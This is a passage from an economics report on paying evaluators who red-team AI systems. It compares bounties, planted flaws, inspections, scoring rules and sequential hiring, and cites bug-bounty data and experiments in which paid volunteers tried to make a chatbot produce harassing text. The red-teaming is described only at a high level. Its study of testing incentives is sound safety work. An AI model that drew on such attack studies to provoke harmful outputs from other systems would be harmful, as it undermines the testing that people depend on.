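The same method works in the running example. Let the first evaluator search ten independent systems, and let the second search all ten again. The first evaluator is paid only if the second finds no missed flaw in any of them. Diligence raises the first evaluator's chance of passing this test from 35% to 60%, so a fee of about $400,000 is enough to justify the $100,000 of effort. The expected payment is roughly $24,000 per system instead of $190,000. However, a diligent evaluator still has a 40% chance of earning nothing for ten careful searches.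 Bohren and Kravitz considered workers who make honest mistakes and concluded that the firm should still bundle as many tasks as it can. It should allow for mistakes by checking less often, not by forgiving the mismatches it finds.

Checking less often raises the first evaluator's fee. If the principal hires the second evaluator only one time in ten and pays the fee unless a missed flaw turns up, the fee must be $2 million, and the principal pays it nearly every time. The principal could instead pay only when the second evaluator has searched and found nothing new. The fee is still $2 million, but it is now paid less than one time in ten, so the expected payment is back at $190,000 and the principal saves most of the cost of the second search. Bohren and Kravitz (2016) point out in *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* that the second arrangement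 depends on trust. A firm that can hide the second report will claim it never ordered one. If workers expect that, the firm has to pay them unless it shows that the two reports differ, and it does best to check a substantial share of the work.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The image workers earn their pay by agreeing with each other, which suggests a simpler rule for evaluators: pay both if their reports match. But two idle evaluators always match, because both file clean reports. In the running example, the rule gives you no reason to work even if your colleague does. If you idle, your reports match 90% of the time, because your colleague finds a flaw only 10% of the time. If you work too, they still match 90% of the time, because the matches you gain by catching the same flaws as your colleague are offset by those you lose by catching flaws your colleague misses. If each evaluator's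 chance of detecting an existing flaw were below 50%, working would make a match less likely.

Azrieli (2021), in *Monitoring experts*, studied paying for agreement in a setting that suits it better. A decision maker hires experts to judge which of two states of the world holds, and harder work makes each expert's judgement more accurate. She can't check the answer before she has to pay. The cheapest contract that gets honest work from the experts pays only when all their reports match. In one of Azrieli's examples, two experts each spend effort worth 0.625 to be right 75% of the time. Each earns 10 for a match, or 6.25 on average, which is ten times the cost of the effort. The US National Science Foundation tried something similar in 2013, when it had grant applicants review one another's proposals and adjusted each applicant's own ranking by how closely their reviews matched the overall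 result.

The two experts could also agree on an answer beforehand, do no work and collect 10 each. Azrieli proves that no contract of this kind can rule out idleness. If everyone else is idle, their reports are unrelated to the truth, so learning the truth does not help an expert match them. The decision maker can make idleness less attractive by adding a third permitted answer with carefully chosen payments. In the example, this cuts the best idle payoff to about 5, while honest experts keep about 5.6 after their effort. Azrieli also suggests that idle experts who cannot talk may struggle to match when neither answer stands out. In safety testing, however, "I found no problems" stands out because it is the obvious report for an evaluator who has done no work.

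Online employers often use questions with known answers, which are their closest equivalent to planted flaws. Bohren and Kravitz argue that giving the same task to two workers is better, because a firm that pays workers to classify images it has already classified learns nothing from their work. This objection is much weaker for AI systems, because the planted flaw sits in the same system as any real flaw and one search covers both. Unlike a second image worker, a second evaluator may also catch what the first one missed. That is a good reason to hire one, but a planted flaw is a far cheaper way to motivate the first evaluator.

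### Waiting for the outcome

Deployment can replace the second evaluator. After a clean report, the principal withholds the fee and pays it if no flaw surfaces within a set period. If the evaluator finds a flaw, she pays the same fee immediately, because otherwise the evaluator would gain nothing by searching. If every missed flaw surfaces, s is 1 and the fee is $100,000. The evaluator collects it 90% of the time, so the expected payment is $90,000.

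Deferred pay is a way around limited liability. As Bohren and Kravitz explain, a firm that cannot fine a worker can add the amount of the fine to the worker's pay in advance and take it back if things go wrong. The worker stands to lose the same amount, but the firm's expected bill goes up by the amount of the fine.

When an evaluator's conclusion is a matter of degree, the principal can use a *scoring rule*, which pays a forecaster according to the probability they state and what then happens. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the principal pays a fixed sum, minus a fraction of that sum equal to the squared error. An evaluator who believes there is an 11.1% chance of a flaw expects a squared error of 0.099 if they report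 that probability and 0.111 if they claim the system is certainly safe, so they expect to earn more by reporting honestly.

The rule also rewards work, because a better-informed forecast has a smaller expected error. In the running example, an idle evaluator's best forecast is 20%, with an expected error of 0.16. A diligent evaluator either finds the flaw or states 11.1%, which lowers the expected error to 0.089. For that reduction to raise the expected payment by $10,000, the fixed sum must be about $141,000. The expected payment is then about $128,000, more than the $90,000 for a simple deferred fee, but it buys an honest probability even when the evaluator has only a suspicion that nobody could verify.

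Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, studied how to get the most effort from a forecaster who learns over time, such as an analyst who searches a company's accounts for a red flag before an investment and privately decides when to stop. They found that a single forecast at the end gives as strong an incentive as reports along the way if the analyst can find only red flags and never a sign that all is well, which describes the search for a flaw fairly well. The same is true if a discovery settles the question completely, or if finding nothing leaves the analyst's opinion unchanged. In other cases, the payer may need reports along the way, with rewards that shrink over time. Even when one final forecast is enough, the best payment rule may guarantee the forecaster something for a wrong answer, because that can encourage effort early on.

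All of this works only if the truth becomes known. Shao and Fang, two computer scientists at Tsinghua University, show that when it does, the best contract pays only for a report that matches it. In Azrieli's example, basing payment on the true state would cut the expected payment to each expert from 6.25 to 3.75. But Azrieli studies contracts without that option because the truth often becomes known too late or not at all, as with a proposal to slow global warming.

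Dangerous flaws in AI systems pose the same difficulty. If only one missed flaw in ten surfaces before the payment date, the deferred fee rises to $1 million and the expected payment to $990,000. That is more than twice the $400,000 the principal would expect to lose by releasing the system untested. A later payment date would let more flaws surface, but an evaluator who values money 10% less for each year of delay needs about $169,000 in five years to match $100,000 today. By then the people who did the search may have left the firm. The developer will also have updated the system several times, so the evaluator can plausibly argue that an update introduced the flaw. And if an evaluator's warning persuades the principal not to release the system, no one can learn from deployment whether the warning was right.

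### Inspecting the work

The principal can also check what the evaluator did. Suppose she can hire an inspector for $5,000 to read the logs, transcripts and timesheets. The inspector recognises an idle evaluator 80% of the time and never accuses a diligent one. If the principal withholds the fee when the inspector reports idleness, a fee of $12,500 is enough to make work worthwhile for the evaluator. Including the inspection, she pays $17,500.

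The table compares this with the other arrangements for the first search and for the fifth, which follows four clean reports. It leaves out the cost of planting a flaw and the second evaluator's pay.

| Arrangement | Fee or prize, first search | Expected cost | Fee or prize, fifth search | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty for a real flaw | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1.3 million | $10,000 |
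| Bonus for a planted flaw | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Fee, lost if a second evaluator finds a missed flaw | $200,000 | $190,000 | $2.6 million | $2.59 million |
| Fee, lost if deployment reveals a missed flaw (all surface) | $100,000 | $90,000 | $1.3 million | $1.29 million |
| The same, if one missed flaw in ten surfaces | $1 million | $990,000 | $13 million | $12.99 million |
| Fee, lost if an inspector reports idleness | $12,500 | $17,500 | $12,500 | $17,500 |

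Planted flaws and inspections cost the same for the fifth search as for the first, because their results depend on what the evaluator did and not on whether the system has a real flaw. But $17,500 can still be too much, because the fifth search saves the principal only about $15,400 on average. That covers the $10,000 of effort and the $5,000 inspection, but not the $2,500 of rent in the fee as well. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues give a starker case in *Clause for Concern*. Effort that costs 1 produces a benefit of 2, but the payer can confirm the effort only through an inspection that costs another 1, so the payer gains nothing even though the work is worth doing.

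How well an inspection works depends on what the records can show. An inspector can see from logs that nobody opened the system until the last afternoon, that the evaluator never tried a whole category of attack, or that the same prompt appears four thousand times with small changes. It is much harder to tell from logs whether a competent person thought hard about where to look, and an evaluator can pad them by having another AI model write prompts all night. If padding costs $1,000 and lowers the inspector's chance of spotting idleness from 80% to 30%, the fee must rise to $30,000. Timesheets are even easier to fake. Records kept by someone else, such as the developer's own list of the queries it received, are more reliable. According to Bohren and Kravitz, the British Admiralty applied this principle by having the lieutenants and masters on each ship keep their own journals of the captain's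 conduct, then comparing the journals when the ship reached shore.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in theory, inspecting at random can cut the cost of inspection to almost nothing. The paper studies a customer who pays an AI company for text and cannot see whether the company has used a cheaper model. The customer can pay to inspect the results more closely. By inspecting more rarely and promising larger payments to those who pass, she can bring the cost of inspection as close to zero as she likes. In the running example, the principal could inspect one evaluator in a hundred, pay $1.25 million to any who passed, and pay everyone else nothing. Her expected cost would be $12,550, but no real evaluator would want a job with at most a 1% chance of being paid.

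Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions that exclude such contracts. The first is that an inspection may lower the pay but never raise it. The $12,500 fee already satisfies this restriction, and under it random checks save the principal money only if an inspection costs more than $12,500. If an inspection costs less, she does better to inspect every time. The second is that the customer cannot commit to inspecting, so she can only threaten inspections she would be willing to carry out. The principal has this problem too. Once a clean report has arrived, paying $5,000 to check it saves her money on the fee only if she thinks the evaluator is at least as likely to have idled as to have worked. If the contract works as intended, she will think the evaluator more likely worked, so she would do well to pay the inspector in advance.

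Using a cheap signal to decide when to inspect saves more. Saig and colleagues tested this on benchmark data for three OpenAI models. The signal was the length of an answer, and the inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. She had short answers inspected and paid $0.47 for those that beat the reference. Assuming such an answer was worth $2 to her, this left her 14% better off than under the best contract that did not base inspection on length.

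The rock band Van Halen used a planted test as an easy way to tell whether a venue had read its contract carefully. Bohren and Kravitz quote the singer's account of a clause, buried in a 53-page contract rider, that banned brown M&M's backstage. If he saw one, he had the whole production checked, because a venue that had missed the clause might also have missed the weight limits.

An AI principal can combine the two methods in the same way. She plants a flaw and pays $12,500 to any evaluator who finds it. An inspector reads the logs of those who miss it, and she pays them the same $12,500 if they pass. A diligent evaluator misses the planted flaw half the time, so inspections cost $2,500 on average and the total is $15,000. That is $5,000 more than the planted-flaw bonus alone, but it pays every diligent evaluator instead of only half of them. Evaluators who find the planted flaw early can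 still stop there, so she should also have the inspector read some of their logs.

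## Do testers work harder or better when the pay changes?

The payment calculations so far assume that evaluators search whenever searching pays better than idling, and that a diligent search always has the same chance of success. Real testers may need much larger rewards before they change their habits. They may also try harder without finding more problems, because effort cannot always make up for a lack of skill. The evidence on both points comes mainly from software security and from paid volunteers who spent about half an hour trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

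### Google's larger rewards

Google's main bug bounty programme kept its rewards roughly constant from 2013 until July 2024, when it raised the maximum for bugs in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, studied 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 outside researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They measured the response as an *elasticity*, the percentage rise in bugs reported divided by the percentage rise in the average reward Google actually paid. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of reported bugs.

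| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptional report, in the reviewers' view | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| In the most sensitive services | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The monthly figures in the last row are calculated from the shares of bugs that Wang and colleagues report. They represent about one bug every three months before the change and about 20 bugs in the six months after it. The confidence interval is so wide because these counts are small.

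Severity is probably a better guide than Google's tiers for a principal who fears a dangerous flaw, because the tiers describe the service under attack and severity describes the attack. The average reward for a high-severity or critical bug more than tripled, from $2,292 to $7,558, and Google received 55% more of them. But their share of all bugs rose only from 28% to 32%, which could be chance. The share of bugs in ordinary Google applications fell by about half, so the money seems to have changed where people looked more than how dangerous their findings were.

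Higher rewards also go to people who would have reported their bugs anyway. Based on the published averages, Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, and it received 13 more bugs a month. Even if the new rewards caused the whole increase, each extra bug cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average reward of $4,175, though Google also received better bugs. By the same calculation, each extra exceptional report cost about $16,800, not far above the average reward of $13,000 for such reports, so much less of that money went to reports Google would have received at the old rates.

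The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, and the vast majority never found a valid bug. But a small group who joined after July 2024 found far more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and none of them had moved over from another Google programme. Veterans also found more exceptional bugs and more bugs in the most sensitive services. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, for whom rewards are a major source of income, from people who come across a bug while using a Google product. People in the second group need a reward large enough to make writing the report worthwhile, but raising it further won't lead them to find more bugs.

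The evidence that the new rewards caused these increases is stronger for bugs in the most sensitive services than for bugs overall. Two Google programmes that kept their old reward schedules saw no significant increase in bugs, which is evidence against a general surge in bug hunting. When Wang and colleagues compared the trends just before and just after July 2024, they found a significant jump for bugs in the most sensitive services but not for bugs overall. The overall increase disappears if they leave out Google's cloud products, which got a separate programme, with its own publicity, in October 2024. The increases in exceptional bugs and in bugs in the most sensitive services remain. Google also rewrote its list of rewards in July 2024, with new headings for the tiers, so reviewers may have started to label some bugs differently. In late 2025, bug reports for the most sensitive services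 seemed to taper off, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier bugs.

None of this shows how hard researchers searched. Google hears from them only when they think they have found something, so it has no record of unsuccessful searches. An increase in exceptional reports may come from deeper searches, better write-ups of the same bugs, or skilled researchers moving from another company's programme. Only the first of these helps a principal who has already hired her evaluators.

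### Paying for new kinds of failure

*Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026) reports two experiments by Dominik Rehse, Sebastian Valet and Johannes Walter, who could watch their testers at work because they built the testing website. They recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. Each participant held three conversations with a small language model that had loose safeguards, and tried to get it to produce harassing text. An automatic classifier scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment, and participants saw the score at once.

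Red-teamers who work at the same time tend to find the same obvious failures, so the team tested whether bonuses could get them to find different ones. It randomly assigned participants to two groups. In the harm-only group, the bonus for each conversation depended on the harassment score of its best reply. In the novelty group, it depended on harassment multiplied by novelty. A program scored each reply's novelty by comparing it with earlier replies from other conversations in the same group.

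Multiplying by a fraction lowers the bonus, so the novelty group might have done worse because it earned less. To check this, the team used a different novelty scale in each experiment. In April, novelty ran from 0 to 1. A reply with a harassment score of 0.6 and a novelty score of 0.5 earned 30% of the full bonus, compared with 60% in the harm-only group. In July, novelty ran from 1 to 2, so the same reply had a novelty score of 1.5 and earned 90%.

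| Average | April, harm-only | April, novelty | July, harm-only | July, novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty (on the 0 to 1 scale) | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Messages per conversation | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Words per conversation | 130 | 111 | 136 | 150 |

In both April and July, the people with a bonus for novelty got replies that were less harassing and no more novel. They also did worse on the combined score, which the bonus was meant to raise. If the bonus rule made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the combined score about 5% of the time in April and 7% in July. Neither result is strong alone, but the two agree, and the drop in harassment is less likely to be due to chance (0.5% in April and 1.6% in July).

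Under the models in the earlier sections, this could not have happened in July, because the novelty group earned at least as much as the harm-only group for the same reply. Its members could have ignored novelty, done whatever the harm-only group did, and had the same combined score. Walter's explanation is that people who had to keep two goals in mind became worse at the harder one. The novelty score may also have been a poor guide, since participants could see how close their replies were to earlier ones but not which areas nobody had explored.

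Whether the novelty bonus was good value depends on the novelty scale, for a reason that has little to do with how people behaved. An earlier draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), reports that the novelty group produced more combined score per euro in April but not in July. The averages in the table suggest why. In April the novelty group's bonus was equal to its combined score, so it produced one unit of score per unit of bonus. The harm-only group earned at least 0.222 units of bonus for a combined score of 0.092, or at most 0.41 per unit of bonus. In July, if the new scale added 1 to each novelty score, the novelty group earned about 0.266 units for a combined score of 0.079, or about 0.30 per unit, against 0.40 for the harm-only group. The novelty group looked like a bargain in April because the rule paid so little, and a principal who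 looked only at the cost per unit of score could have missed that she was getting less of it.

The change of scale also gives a rough idea of how higher pay affects testers' work. The novelty group had the same task in both experiments, but its average bonus was more than three times as large in July as in April. The July group wrote 13% more messages and 35% more words. The harm-only group, whose pay terms stayed the same, wrote about 5% more of each, so something other than pay accounts for part of the rise. Harassment scores rose by 17% in the novelty group and by 9% in the harm-only group. On these figures, people wrote a good deal more for the extra money but did only slightly better. The comparison is weak because the experiments ran three months apart with different participants.

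Skill seems to have mattered more. The half of participants who earned the larger bonuses produced nearly all of the combined score. Some gap was expected because the bonuses depend on the same scores, but the other half contributed almost nothing. Walter links this to a 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, which concluded that incentives improve performance mainly in tasks where trying harder helps.

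The novelty bonus had one of its intended effects. Among replies that scored at least 0.5 for harassment, those from the novelty group were 4% to 5% more novel in both experiments. But this comparison leaves out novel attempts that got harmless answers, which were the main way the bonus failed. Walter recommends setting a minimum level of harm before paying anything for novelty. A bounty for verified flaws already has such a minimum, and OpenAI's rule of paying only the first person to succeed rewards novelty in a cruder way. Walter also suggests that testers might do better if they explored widely first and then tried to produce harm, instead of pursuing both goals at once.

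### What testers are told to look for

Testers learn what counts as a finding from their instructions, which a principal can rewrite at almost no cost. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives included fixed pay, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety. One set of instructions contained little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

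They then tested the effect of the instructions, but not of time limits or pay. They adapted five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, gave each version to the same AI attacker, and aimed the resulting attacks at five AI models. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded, which left 20,812 usable results. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of the behaviour to look for and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones.

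The examples and definitions may not have caused these differences, because all 45 versions derive from five documents that also differ in other ways. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied how precisely the instructions named the danger, and this made less difference. The success rate was 18.3% with the broadest wording, 16.1% with intermediate wording and 17.3% with the most specific. They also varied the kind of harm, and naming a different kind typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for attacking a different model. A report of few failures may therefore reflect the instructions nearly as much as the system.

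In the running example, suppose that poor instructions cut the detection probability by a third, from 50% to 33%, which is about the gap between instructions with and without examples. The first bounty must then rise from $100,000 to $150,000, and the principal needs eight clean reports instead of five to meet a 1% standard. If she doesn't realise this and still offers $100,000, evaluators who know the odds and care only about money will not search. Hiring more evaluators may not help, because they usually work from the same instructions and so tend to miss the same things.

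An AI attacker needs no bounty, but the effort of the firm that runs it is still largely hidden. The firm decides how carefully to write the attacker's instructions, how long to let it run and how closely to read the results. All of this takes time or money, and the principal sees little of it.

### From frequent bugs to a single dangerous flaw

Google's products contain a large and changing supply of bugs, so a higher reward can bring in ten times as many from one part of the system. The AI system in the running example has at most one flaw. A diligent search succeeds 10% of the time, and even a perfect one would succeed only 20% of the time. Higher pay can therefore at most double the success rate of an evaluator who is already diligent, so an elasticity of 7 cannot apply here. The cost per extra bug cannot apply either, because Google pays for a steady stream of bugs, while the principal's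 payments may yield none.

Participants on Prolific also saw a new score after every message and finished in little more than half an hour, whereas someone looking for a rare flaw may work for two weeks without any sign of progress. After four clean reports, a diligent evaluator wins the prize once in 130 tries. Neither the Google data nor the Prolific experiments show whether people keep searching carefully at such odds, or whether a $1.3 million prize would persuade them to.

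The importance of skill is more likely to carry over, since results differed widely between people at both Google and Prolific. Most newcomers at Google never found a valid bug, and half of the participants on Prolific contributed almost nothing. A bounty favors skilled evaluators because the same prize is worth more to someone with a better chance of winning it. Suppose a skilled evaluator finds an existing flaw 50% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time, at the same cost. If the skilled one will search for a bounty of $100,000, the unskilled one needs $500,000. A bounty of $125,000 therefore attracts only the skilled one, provided both judge their chances correctly. After three clean reports, these minimums rise to $660,000 and $3.3 million, so a bounty between the two still attracts only the skilled one. A flat fee attracts both equally, so a clean report may come from someone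 who had little chance of finding anything.

These studies do not measure how much the detection probability rises with pay, which a principal still needs to know. She could measure it by planting a flaw for each evaluator to find and randomly varying the size of the bonus. If the larger bonus raised the detection rate from 25% to 50%, she would need about 58 evaluators at each bonus level to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the 5% significance level. Their effort would cost up to $1.16 million in total across both groups. That is a lot for one system, but several developers or insurers could share the cost and use the results to decide which evaluators to hire again.

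## Why hire evaluators one after another?

A principal who wants five searches of a system can keep one evaluator for five rounds, hire a new one each round, or hire five at once. If all the searches are diligent and independent, five clean reports are equally good evidence in each case, but the amount she has to pay to get diligent searches varies a great deal.

### Keeping the same evaluator

If a different evaluator works in each of two rounds of the running example, the principal offers a bounty of $100,000 in the first round and $180,000 in the second, and neither evaluator earns a rent.

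Now suppose she offers the same two prizes to one evaluator for both rounds. An evaluator who works in both rounds just covers the cost of the effort. If the evaluator idles in the first round and files a clean report, the principal lowers her estimate of the chance of a flaw to 11.1%, but the evaluator knows that nobody has searched and still puts it at 20%. The second search then has a 10% chance of winning $180,000. That is worth $18,000 on average and takes $10,000 of effort, so idling first earns $8,000. The evaluator can earn the same amount by searching in the first round, hiding any flaw, and reporting it in the second round for the bigger prize.

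The principal can remove both temptations by offering $180,000 in both rounds. Working in the first round then earns $8,000 after costs, as much as idling does, and there is no reason to hold back a find. But the evaluator keeps that $8,000 as rent. The principal pays $27,000 on average for effort that costs $19,000. (The second round takes place only 90% of the time, since a find in the first ends the search.)

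A replacement evaluator has to learn the system, which also costs money. The principal needs a replacement only if the first report is clean, so changing evaluators is cheaper as long as training the replacement costs less than about $8,900.

With more rounds the rent grows quickly, because each extra round raises the bounty in all the earlier ones.

| Rounds with one evaluator | Bounty in every round | Average cost of effort | Rent | Cost per newcomer at which changing every round stops paying |
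| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100,000 | $10,000 | none | – |
| 2 | $180,000 | $19,000 | $8,000 | $8,900 |
| 3 | $340,000 | $27,500 | $32,000 | $18,300 |
| 4 | $660,000 | $35,750 | $88,000 | $34,200 |
| 5 | $1.3 million | $43,875 | $208,000 | $61,400 |

She can avoid most of this without changing evaluators every round. If one evaluator does the first three rounds and another does the last two, the total rent is $40,000 instead of $208,000, and she has to familiarise only one newcomer.

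Leaving the evaluator unsure of a second round also helps. If the first evaluator has only an even chance of getting it, idling in the first round is worth $4,000 to them, and a first bounty of $140,000 is enough to make them work. This works because the principal pays each bounty as soon as the evaluator demonstrates a flaw. If she held money back until the last round, evaluators who feared losing the job before then would have less reason to work. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* finds that several natural contracts for a fixed number of tasks fail when the customer can stop at any time.

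### When the same evaluator is worth the rent

These figures assume that a second search by the same person is only as good as a newcomer's, but it may well be better. Suppose an evaluator who worked in the first round knows the system well enough to find a remaining flaw 70% of the time, while one who idled has learned nothing and has only a 50% chance. Idling in the first round then means giving up this advantage, so the bounty falls to about $128,600 in each round and the rent to about $2,900. The better second search also prevents another $40,000 of expected loss, so the principal should keep this evaluator even if familiarising a newcomer costs nothing.

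A returning evaluator's second search may also be worse than a newcomer's, because people who have missed something once tend to look in the same places again. If the returning evaluator finds a remaining flaw only 25% of the time, the bounty must be $360,000 in both rounds and the rent rises to $26,000. Two clean reports then leave an 8.6% chance of a flaw, compared with 5.9% if a newcomer does the second search. A principal who does not know how returning evaluators compare with newcomers could plant a new flaw in the second round and measure how often each group finds it.

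A firm that tests the same developers for years faces a further problem, which *Both eyes open* (2023) analyses in a model of private regulators competing to oversee AI companies. When a regulator is good at detecting unsafe conduct, the companies behave safely and it has nobody to catch. A bounty then pays nothing for high quality, so the regulator lets its quality fall but stays in business, which gives a false impression of safety. In the running example, if developers expect good testing and so take enough care to lower the prior chance of a flaw from 20% to 5%, the first bounty has to rise from $100,000 to $400,000.

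### What happens in more general models

The running example is a small case of what economists call contracting for experimentation, in which an agent works on a project that may or may not be able to succeed. In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2013) assume that a project can succeed only if it is good and the agent is working on it, and that success is either public or something the agent can prove. An evaluator kept for several rounds is in the same situation if a "good project" is a system with a flaw and "success" is finding that flaw.

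Their solution includes a rule for the bounty in every round before the last. Write δ for the value today of a dollar paid one round later. Then

bounty now = (1 − δ) × one-round bounty + δ × next round's bounty,

where the one-round bounty is what would be enough if the job ended after this round. If delay costs nothing, δ is 1 and the bounty is the same in every round, as in the table above. If δ is 0.9, the first bounty in the two-round example is $172,000 and the second is $180,000. An evaluator who idles now has to wait for the gain, so the principal needs to offer slightly less to prevent it.

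Halac and colleagues do not impose limited liability, so the principal can charge the agent for the job at the start. In the running example, she would charge $8,000 for the two-round contract and recover the whole rent. She can no longer do this when agents also know more than she does about their own ability. She then has to offer different contracts and let each agent choose. If it is efficient for abler agents to work longer, they do so and keep a rent, while less able agents often stop sooner than would be efficient. The principal shortens the less able agents' contract to make it less tempting to abler agents, who would succeed more often under it.

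It is not always efficient for the more able agent to work longer, though. An able agent is more likely to find a flaw in any given round, but their failure to find one is also stronger evidence that there is no flaw. In the running example, where the detection probability is 50%, a first report of no flaw leaves an 11.1% chance that one exists. If the detection probability were 10%, the same report would leave an 18.4% chance.

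Hiring an agent costs more when they cannot prove what they found. Gerardi and Maestri (2012), in *A principal–agent model of sequential testing*, give the example of a drug company that hires scientists to look for a side-effect. Tests can miss the side-effect but never falsely detect it. The company sees neither the tests nor the results, so the scientists could skip the work and claim any result. The company learns the truth once the drug is on sale, and the scientists have limited liability.

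The best contract, like Shao and Fang's, pays only when the report agrees with the truth. The payment for correctly reporting a side-effect rises over time, as negative tests make the scientists less hopeful, but its discounted value falls so that they report a positive result immediately. Gerardi and Maestri divide the scientists' rent into parts due to hidden effort and hidden results. A more accurate test increases the rent from hidden effort, because each honest negative result is more discouraging and idling therefore preserves more optimism. It reduces the rent from hidden results, because guessing is riskier when a real search would probably have found the answer.

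In one round of the running example, suppose evaluators can warn of a flaw but cannot prove it, and deployment always reveals whether there is one. The principal still needs to pay $100,000 for a correct warning. But an evaluator who warns without looking is right 20% of the time and earns $20,000 on average. To make an honest search as attractive, the principal must also pay $25,000 for a correct clean report. Her expected payment is then $30,000, three times what she pays when evaluators can prove the flaws they find.

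Gerardi and Maestri prove that hidden effort also shortens the search in their model. In the running example, a third round with the same evaluator prevents $50,000 of expected loss and adds $32,500 in effort and rent. A fourth would prevent $25,000 and add $64,250, so the principal stops after three. Hiring a new evaluator for the fourth round would add only about $8,250, plus the cost of learning the system.

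The principal could instead let the evaluator decide how long to search. *Simple Contracts for Due Diligence and Execution* (Balmaceda, Caldentey and Cufré, 2025) compares the two options for an expert who investigates a project and then recommends whether to go ahead. The principal does better by setting the length herself when the expert has good alternative work or learns slowly.

### Leads that evaluators keep to themselves

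Evaluators often find hints of a flaw without finding the flaw itself. If a model answers half of a dangerous question and then refuses, for example, an experienced tester can infer that a complete answer is probably within reach. The principal would like to know about such a lead, because it shows that more searching is worthwhile and that she could motivate it with a smaller prize.

*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies this kind of information. An agent works on a project whose quality is high or low. Work may produce a success that everyone can see, which is more likely if quality is high. It may also produce a finding that only the agent sees, such as a promising microscope reading in drug research, and this happens only if quality is high. The agent's effort is hidden, the agent has limited liability, and the principal can make pay depend on anything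 the agent reports.

Under the best contract, the bonus for success nevertheless depends only on the date, not on the reports. The bonus rises during a research stage and then drops to a low, constant level at which only an agent with a finding continues to work. In Li's worked example, where a period of work costs 1, the bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for three periods and 2 from then on.

After a finding, a bonus of 2 would be enough to keep the agent working from the start. But if reporting the finding cut the bonus to 2, the agent would hide it and work for the higher amount. Being able to prove the finding makes no difference, because proof stops agents from inventing findings, and the principal's problem is that they hide them. The bonus rises during the research stage because early work may also produce a finding, which makes all the remaining high bonuses easier to win. As fewer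 of those remain, this incentive weakens, so the bonus must be larger to keep the agent working.

In the running example, an evaluator whose lead proves that a flaw exists has a 50% chance of finding it with one more search, so a $20,000 bounty would be enough to make that search worthwhile. But if the principal cut the bounty from $180,000 to $20,000 for anyone who reported a lead, an evaluator would make $80,000 on average from the next search by hiding the lead and nothing by reporting it, so the principal should leave the bounty unchanged. After the paid rounds end, the principal can keep a standing offer of $20,000, which will attract only people who already have a lead.

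If the bonus rises over time, an evaluator who finds a flaw early has a reason to hide it and report it later. Li notes that an agent who can hide a success would wait for the higher bonus, and in safety testing the evaluator usually sees a flaw before anyone else does. Li also finds conditions under which a bonus that never rises is best. The flat $180,000 bonus over two rounds does not rise.

None of these models was written for AI evaluators. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that such work has many possible applications to AI evaluations, and points to research on how to choose the order in which people act and what each of them learns. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a research programme, the Alignment Project, with a section for economists. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists information design, mechanism design,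 bounded rationality and collusion among its problems, but it mostly examines the incentives of the AI model rather than those of a person hired to test it. UK AISI also supports a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on mechanism and information design for alignment and control. No published model seems to combine hiring evaluators in sequence, hidden effort and a certificate at the end.

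### What to tell a newcomer

Hiring a new evaluator for each search avoids the rent that comes from engaging the same one repeatedly, but the prize still rises to $1.3 million by the fifth search if each evaluator knows how many before them have failed. The principal can prevent this increase by not telling them.

Suppose she picks five evaluators, puts them in random order and calls them one at a time until somebody finds a flaw. She tells them this procedure, but not their place in the order. The chance that there is a flaw is 20% when the first evaluator is called and 1.5% when the fifth is. For an evaluator who is called without knowing her place, the chance averages 8.8%, and a diligent search finds a flaw 4.4% of the time. The same bounty of about $226,000 is therefore enough to motivate each evaluator.

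She expects to pay about $43,900 with or without the secrecy, because in both cases she just covers the effort. But the secrecy cuts the largest prize to about a sixth of what it was, which makes it easier to finance and reduces the temptation to commit fraud. Even a principal who cannot pay more than $500,000 can now pay for all five searches.

The arrangement also works when evaluators distrust each other. The bounty is large enough to motivate even an evaluator who believes that all the others are diligent. An evaluator who suspects that earlier ones idled has more reason to search, because the flaw is more likely to still be there.

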